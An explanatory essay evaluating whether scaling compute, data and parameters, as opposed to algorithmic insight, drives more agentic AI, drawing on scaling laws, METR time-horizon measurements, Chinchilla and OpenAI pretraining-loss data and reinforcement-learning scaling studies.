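# Scaling compute, data and parameters versus algorithmic insight as a route to more agentic AI

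## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training process sets the parameters by working through examples. A developer who wants a more capable network can scale up by training a bigger network on more data with more computation, leaving the method much the same. The developer can also look for a better method, such as a new network design or training procedure, that gets more capability out of the same resources. In practice, developers do both at once. The balance between the two affects who ends up with the most capable systems, because large-scale computation costs a great deal of money and an idea may cost very little.

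The same question arises for agentic systems, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) answered it in a few sentences in section 4.2.2 of *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They worry there that agentic systems will strengthen the "coding elite", Burrell and Fourcade's term for a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors.

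1. Scaling up compute, data and parameters is a significant way to increase a system's agency.
2. Scaling up is "in some sense easier than deriving fundamental algorithmic insights".
3. Large industrial laboratories produce most of the large-scale results in machine learning.
4. So it is plausible that these laboratories will continue to be the ones that deploy, and profit most from, increasingly agentic systems.

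The conclusion about large laboratories follows only if "easier" means that scaling gives dependable results to those who can pay for it, and if no one else can pay. If "easier" meant cheaper, a university or a start-up could scale too, and nothing would follow about large laboratories. Chan and colleagues do not define the word, but they probably mean reliable, because they stress elsewhere in the paper that scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, make performance predictable from compute and data. They also assume, without saying so, that a small group with a clever method cannot reach the same level of agency on a small budget, and that whatever a large laboratory builds will not soon be available elsewhere at a low price.

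Chan and colleagues call scale "a significant way" to raise agency, which leaves room for others, and say only that their conclusion "seems plausible". In answering objections, they add that they do not expect systems with much greater agency soon, and that acting capably over long periods is a real obstacle that researchers may or may not overcome. But they think continued scaling would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems even without a significant technical breakthrough. As support, they cite scaling laws for language models and (more tentatively at the time) for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They also cite reports that some abilities, including sequential reasoning, appear only in models above a certain size. Both kinds of evidence concern performance in general, so applying them to agency requires a further inference, which depends on what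 agency is.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics and propose that a system has more agency the more it has of them, especially in combination. They decline to draw a line between agents and other programs. Their example is writing a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the relevant results, reads them, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system takes a topic and returns the review.

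A user might ask an AI system to write a literature review. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how, for example when the user supplies a topic but no list of papers. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between, as when it browses the web and compiles the document itself. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as a review that expert readers would rate highly. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, as when what it finds in the first ten papers determines which bibliographies it opens next.

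Agency in this sense doesn't involve consciousness or moral responsibility, which the paper sets aside. It also differs from autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without an operator. Chan and colleagues class many factory robots as autonomous but not agentic, because the robots work within the factory and affect only what they are making.

Whether scaling makes a model more agentic depends partly on the definition of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of domains in which a system can act. The four characteristics above do not include generality. A larger language model that can handle law and chemistry as well as code is therefore more agentic under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, but not under the earlier one unless it also plans further ahead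 or needs less instruction.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a more basic complaint. It cites the paper by Chan and colleagues among several recent works that have done little to repair older, incomplete definitions of agency, which rely on undefined terms such as "action" and "goal". The objection has some force. Claiming that one system is more agentic than another requires some way to compare degrees of agency, even without a sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and in 2023 there was hardly any. Chan and colleagues themselves listed metrics for agency as future work.

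### What a time horizon captures

The nearest thing to such a metric came two years later from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and estimated each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it would complete half the time. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better logical reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes.

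Of the four characteristics, a time horizon is closest to a measure of long-term planning. A job that takes a skilled person several hours usually has stages that build on one another, and a system that cannot keep track of them will fail. A time horizon also partly measures underspecification, since the system has to find its own way to the result. But it does so only when the result itself is clearly defined, since, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, METR's tasks could all be scored automatically by a program. It measures goal-directedness indirectly, because a system that drifts off the task will not complete it. It does not measure directness of impact, because a system can have a very long horizon in a test environment and never affect anything outside it.

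Two cautions apply even to the planning part. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. A system with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes, or might fail at a tedious but simple job that runs all day. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a steady doubling time need not mean a steady gain in the underlying ability.

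Directness of impact depends largely on how a system is deployed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, describes autonomy as a spectrum based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A company can change how directly a product acts without changing any of the model's parameters. It can remove a confirmation box, which moves the product along that spectrum, or it can grant or withhold write access to a computer, which the index requires of every system it lists.

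This narrows the claim that scale increases agency, because more compute cannot by itself give a system permission to act. It can make the system competent enough for a developer or customer to want to grant permission, and Chan and colleagues argue that the incentive to do so is strong because each human intervention takes time and money. But this second causal step also depends on commercial judgement, regulation and trust, so it could fail even if scaling makes the system competent. A firm may also give wide permissions to a fairly weak model.

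### Parameters, data and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and a model's size usually means its parameter count, N. Data, for a language model, is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

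For the standard kind of language model, training compute in operations (C), the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens of training text (D) are related by a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives it by counting operations. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4N, so the total is 6N for each token.

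Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six puts its training compute at about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who built Chinchilla, give its intended budget as 5.76 × 10²³, so the rule is accurate to about 2 per cent here. Compute is thus roughly proportional to the product of parameters and data rather than a separate third ingredient, and doubling both of them quadruples it.

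### Where the confidence in scale comes from

The idea that computation is the dependable route to better AI predates today's large language models. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from seventy years of research that general methods that use computation have in the end beaten all others by a wide margin. In chess, Go and speech recognition, building in expert knowledge helped for a while and then held progress back. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 was built on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models that did far more computation outperformed systems with hand-coded knowledge of words,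 phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay opposes putting human knowledge of a particular domain into a system by hand, which is narrower than opposing algorithmic ideas in general. The successes he describes also depended on methods that somebody had to invent, including self-play and the hidden Markov model (the statistical technique behind the advance in speech). He singles out search and learning because they keep improving as computation grows, and he urges researchers to build methods that can discover things for themselves, which is itself algorithmic research. Read this way, the essay supports the view that scale is powerful but not that it can replace insight, since extra computation helps only if a method can use it.

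A second difference is that Sutton's ultimate reason is the falling price of computation, which helps anyone with a fixed budget. Chan and colleagues' conclusion instead requires some buyers to get far ahead of others by spending more.

The essay argued from history, and the following year Kaplan and colleagues measured how scale affects language models. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other quantities did not limit the model's performance, and some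 of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The gains are regular but small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and ten times the compute, allocated well, multiplies it by about 0.89.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly matters at a given number of parameters. That comparison was between variants of the transformer, itself an algorithmic advance only a few years old at the time, so it doesn't show that design in general is unimportant.

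On how to spend a growing budget, they advised putting most of it into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this to be a mistake. The earlier experiments had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training makes ever smaller adjustments) for every model, and this made shorter training runs look worse than they needed to be, and so made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. After training over 400 models with schedules matched to the length of the run, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They summarised the results in a formula:

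L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the part that scaling cannot remove, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B and the exponents α and β come from fitting the formula to the training runs. More text helps little if the parameter term dominates, because the model lacks the capacity to absorb it, and more parameters help little if the data term dominates, because there is too little text to train them fully.

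The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the paper's other two methods and the 20 to 1 ratio of Chinchilla itself. The corrected fit, L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, brings the ratio back to about 20. The correction doesn't change the main finding, but it is a reason to be cautious about the precision of such formulas.

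The formula, with its corrected constants, can be used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Gopher has a parameter penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, for a predicted loss of 1.97. This tiny difference in loss accompanied a rise from 60.0 to 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and data, would lower the predicted loss to about 1.92, removing roughly a third of the loss that scaling could still eliminate.

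The formula predicts loss well, but it doesn't include agency, and how loss relates to anything a user would notice is a separate empirical question. The formula is also an empirical model rather than a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local models whose slopes can change from one experimental regime to another.

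The comparison also shows that scaling and insight are hard to separate. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute because its developers had found a better way to divide that compute between model size and training data. This was an algorithmic improvement, since it produced more capability from the same resources. But the developers found it by running hundreds of training experiments, which only a well-funded laboratory could have done.

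### Effective compute

Methods improve while budgets grow, so growth in the number of operations understates how much more a developer can do each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by a factor for how efficiently current methods use it. If a new method reaches a given level of performance with a third of the operations, 10²⁴ operations with the new method are equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ with the old.

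In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, warning that each estimate is uncertain. On these figures, larger budgets have contributed more to the growth in physical compute than cheaper chips have. That fits the concern about rich laboratories better than it fits the mechanism in Sutton's essay.

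Effective compute is convenient for forecasting, but it combines scale and insight into a single number, so a chart of rising effective compute cannot show which of them caused the increase. It also assumes that switching to a better method is always equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Some methods give a larger gain the larger the training run, so no single factor describes them. And if a new method makes possible something the old one could not do with any amount of compute, no factor can represent the improvement.

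## Does training larger models on more data make them more agentic?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts the next token, but they don't predict its agency. Anyone who claims that scale increases agency therefore has to show how better next-token prediction helps a model complete long tasks.

An agent built on a language model runs in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action as text, such as a command to run or a change to a file. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model writes again. Each action is in effect a prediction of what should come next in that record, so a model that is better at predicting what a competent programmer would type should pick good commands more often. This matters more in a job of two hundred commands than in a short one, because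 each command is another chance to make a mistake.

### How small gains in accuracy compound

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that steps do not influence one another, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Setting that to one half gives the length of task that the system completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

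A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right can complete a job of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.5 per cent the figure is 138, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693. When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job the system can handle, even though an improvement from 99 to 99.5 per cent would hardly show up on a test of short questions.

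Under the same assumptions, a system's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is always about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly a fifth, so the steps in real tasks evidently vary in difficulty. Some hour-long tasks are easy for a model throughout, while others contain one step that it almost always fails.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then tested how well it describes real models. To separate carrying out a plan from knowledge and planning, they gave each model a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model was given some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right, but the larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families kept the total correct for much longer than the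 smaller ones. This is fairly direct evidence that extra parameters let a model carry out a plan correctly for longer, even where a short test shows no difference.

The experiment also contradicted the assumption of a constant p, because accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on. Part of the fall came from the growing length of the record and part from the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by rewriting the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measuring its accuracy on a later turn. The model made more new errors when more of its earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. One would expect this from a text predictor, since a document full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. With a clean record, the largest models remained accurate late in the run, but their accuracy fell once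 the record contained errors. Larger size therefore reduced the effect of length but did not prevent self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

The formula underestimates how long a task an agent can complete if the agent can repair its own mistakes. If an agent fails on 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine failures out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps cause lasting errors, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Kwa and colleagues list recovery from mistakes as one reason time horizons have grown. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, may teach little of this skill, because most published writing and code leaves out the false starts.

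### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Similar arithmetic underlies a dispute over whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Chan and colleagues relied on reports of such jumps. The best-known source of these reports, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. If agency arrived this way, nobody could forecast it by extrapolating from smaller models.

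Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. That is 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5, 3 per cent when p is 0.7 and 35 per cent when p is 0.9, so the score can rise sharply while accuracy on each token improves steadily. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the curve became smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics.

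This makes agency only somewhat more predictable. A customer who wants a working program has no use for a partly correct one, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one, and forecasting when it will rise requires knowing p and the number of steps fairly precisely. The reply also didn't settle the debate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on several tests stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, regardless of model size. The pattern persisted under metrics that give partial credit. The paper argues that loss is a better guide than size to what a model can do, although the thresholds come from observation and no theory predicts them.

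### The time-horizon series and its limits

METR's time horizons are the longest record of anything close to agency. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that no single test was both easy enough to register the models of 2019 and hard enough to challenge those of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. To estimate how long each task takes, METR paid people to attempt it, with extra pay for speed or success, and, according to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Leaving out the people who gave up or ran out of time probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they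 are. METR then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier.

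The last of these numbers is much less certain than the first few. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". This also makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, half the earlier figure, but raises the possibility that the choice of tasks produced the change. Commenters there also noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise in proportion, no longer do. The ratio between them would stay constant if a model improved evenly on every kind of step.

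Other critics doubt that the series describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR's figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that AI systems fail at far shorter tasks in real jobs, which are messier than tests. In OpenAI's internal data, the horizon at 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Some of that slowness may arise because staff are likely to give better systems harder jobs, which keeps success rates down. But the criticism is enough to rule out reading "12 hours" as the amount of ordinary work a system can reliably complete. The horizon's growth matters more than its absolute level for judging the effect of scale.

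### What more compute does when the method stays fixed

Horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did the compute of the companies whose systems METR tested. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if compute drives the horizon. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that goes into training, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods, so that A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

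dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas before the final training run. Dividing both sides by A shows that methods grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. Both exponents are positive, so each gain in A makes the next one harder, and A keeps growing steadily only if E does too. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.) Putting the two equations together gives

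growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the methods stay the same. If training and experiments each take a constant share of all research compute, the horizon's growth rate is γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of the total. Since the horizon and total compute have each grown at a steady rate, γ must have been constant, which makes F a power law. It also follows that if compute grew half as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would too.

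The deduction is valid, but two steady exponential trends are weak evidence of cause, since staff numbers and revenue also grew over those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore examined two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in much the same way, so compute varies while methods barely change. If γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

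Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). However, the points levelled off at the top, so the largest models had shorter horizons than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same body of text. Raw compute then overstates what went into the small models, which were trained on far more text than they could use efficiently. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, with a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, a well-balanced training run could have matched the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama with about a fifth of its compute, whereas the 405-billion-parameter model wasted almost none. Whitfill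 and colleagues adjusted for this kind of inefficiency by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. R² rose to 0.949, but some of the levelling-off remained.

Their estimate of γ is about 0.454. With methods unchanged, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. According to the estimate they cite, frontier training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which alone would roughly double the horizon each year. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the horizon more than triples each year. In the model, the difference comes from better methods, estimated to improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 37.

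This is the cleanest evidence that scale alone increases something like agency, but it is limited. It comes from two model families, Qwen and Llama, neither of which had the reasoning training of later systems. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. One of the benchmarks was GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, on which a model can improve by knowing more chemistry, without taking any actions. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and they describe the overall results as broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

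The forecasts assume that the relationship holds and that compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards, based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending. A system with a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the straight trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays get longer. A one-week horizon arrives seven years late in a version of the model where γ declines as compute grows, compared with two years late in the main version.

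All of this assumes that experimental compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the improvement of methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve their successors ever faster without more hardware. They also tested a model that included human labour, using plausible values for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the simple model. The difference is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. It would be larger if AI systems came to supply much of the labour.

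The forecasts are about total research compute, and the final training run is a small part of that (a tenth, according to the figure used in one check). In this model, compute spent on experiments lengthens horizons by producing better methods. So even if every forecast came true, that would show that compute matters, but not how much of the effect comes from training larger models on more data.

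### Three years in which loss barely moved

Until late 2026, outsiders could not compare time horizons with the pretraining loss of the best commercial models, because the companies kept the losses secret. That November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of a series of base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model is a model after pretraining and before any further training. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), but OpenAI measured it on its own program code, so the values are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

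Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a ninetyfold increase.

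Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). They appear below with the OpenAI losses for the two oldest models and METR's horizons where the sources above give them.

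| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the six models but a lower capability index than o1 or o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their index rises from 130 to 133 to 140.

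A small fall in loss may reflect a large gain in ability, because the two need not be proportional. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay on AI metrics, likens log-loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it. Pachocki adds that the loss has an unknown floor, since no model could predict code with certainty, and that small gains near the floor may correspond to large leaps in ability. But later figures limit how much the floor can explain. OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.76, so the floor must be lower than that, and at least 0.144 of GPT-4o's loss was avoidable. The fall of 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3 removed at most 1.4 per cent of that avoidable loss.

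The growth in agency between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 therefore did not come from better prediction of text, or at least not of code. The likely cause is reinforcement learning and the reasoning models it produced, as Mowshowitz concludes for OpenAI. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that scale increases agency, in which enlarging a model lowers its loss and lower loss leads to longer plans. It fits better with Whitfill and colleagues, whose multiplier A covers every improvement in method, including training that leaves the loss unchanged.

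Pretraining still matters. Pachocki describes it as the source of latent capabilities that later training draws out. GPT-4, at 0.91, could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and OpenAI built its reasoning models on that ability. The same effort might not have been worthwhile with GPT-3.5. Raschka similarly sees pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. The idea is plausible but hard to test after the fact, because one can call any ability that appears later "latent" in the base model. One could test it by giving base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and comparing their time horizons.

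Pretraining could also have been improving while the loss stayed flat. A developer with a more efficient method can reach a lower loss, or reach the old loss with a smaller model that costs less to run. The second case would look the same as stagnation on OpenAI's chart, and Raschka regrets that the chart does not show each model's training compute. Anthropic has disclosed a little more. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024, so these much more capable Claude models used less than three times as much compute, and some used far less than that.

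### The fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the loss series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They call the acceleration "very striking" and ask for more data to help explain it.

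The ratio depends heavily on the slow years before the break. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within about a year of each other, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them, so the pace then was at least half that of 2026. A single trend line through all the data from 2022 to early 2026 averages this drop with the slow years. Over that longer period, the slow years look as unusual as the acceleration.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) bases an explanation on those years and faults METR for omitting it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once, and used its accumulated hardware for a few successively larger runs. The five or six months between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that a major training run takes three to four months. gw presents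 this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is, the stagnation came from OpenAI's failure to scale and isn't evidence that scaling doesn't work. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had already achieved a lower loss during the stagnation.

OpenAI's explanation is similar to gw's. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI systems had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. Only OpenAI can check this claim, so its agreement with gw is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

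The chart may also understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Between the two models, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so if the new tokenizer splits the same file into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and an equally good model shows a loss about 5 per cent higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would become roughly 0.96, and a real improvement could look like almost none. Correcting for this might shorten the flat stretch, but it would not explain why o1 and o3 are so much more capable than GPT-4o, because all three came after the switch.

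The held-out data are another weak point. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. The set also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code, so training on more code would lower the loss on it without an equal gain on other text. Pachocki himself warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

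If the fall in loss is real, OpenAI's systems became considerably more capable over the same period. Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to new capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and reports that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The results came from finished systems, so they reflect any reinforcement learning done after pretraining as well as the lower loss.

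## Does scaling reinforcement learning and inference make systems more agentic?

A model that only predicts text learns about action from what people have written. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a system act and rewards the result, so it is more directly connected with agency. Chan and colleagues cited RL studies in support of scaling, including two that trained agents in simulated worlds.

### Agents trained in games

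A language model's loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but a game-playing agent's score often improves less evenly. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. The curve of score against compute therefore has bumps caused by the game's design.

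Their solution was to measure performance in units of compute. They trained a family of models of different sizes in the same way, and defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least training compute with which any model in the family reaches the same average score. Suppose the cheapest way to reach 12 points takes 10¹⁵ operations. Every agent that averages 12 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, however much compute its own training used. With this measure, the results followed a power law:

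I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants. The formula resembles the one for Chinchilla, with one penalty for a small model and another for too little experience. Once Hilton and colleagues left out the earliest part of training, it fitted three games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task in which the agent labels handwritten digits.

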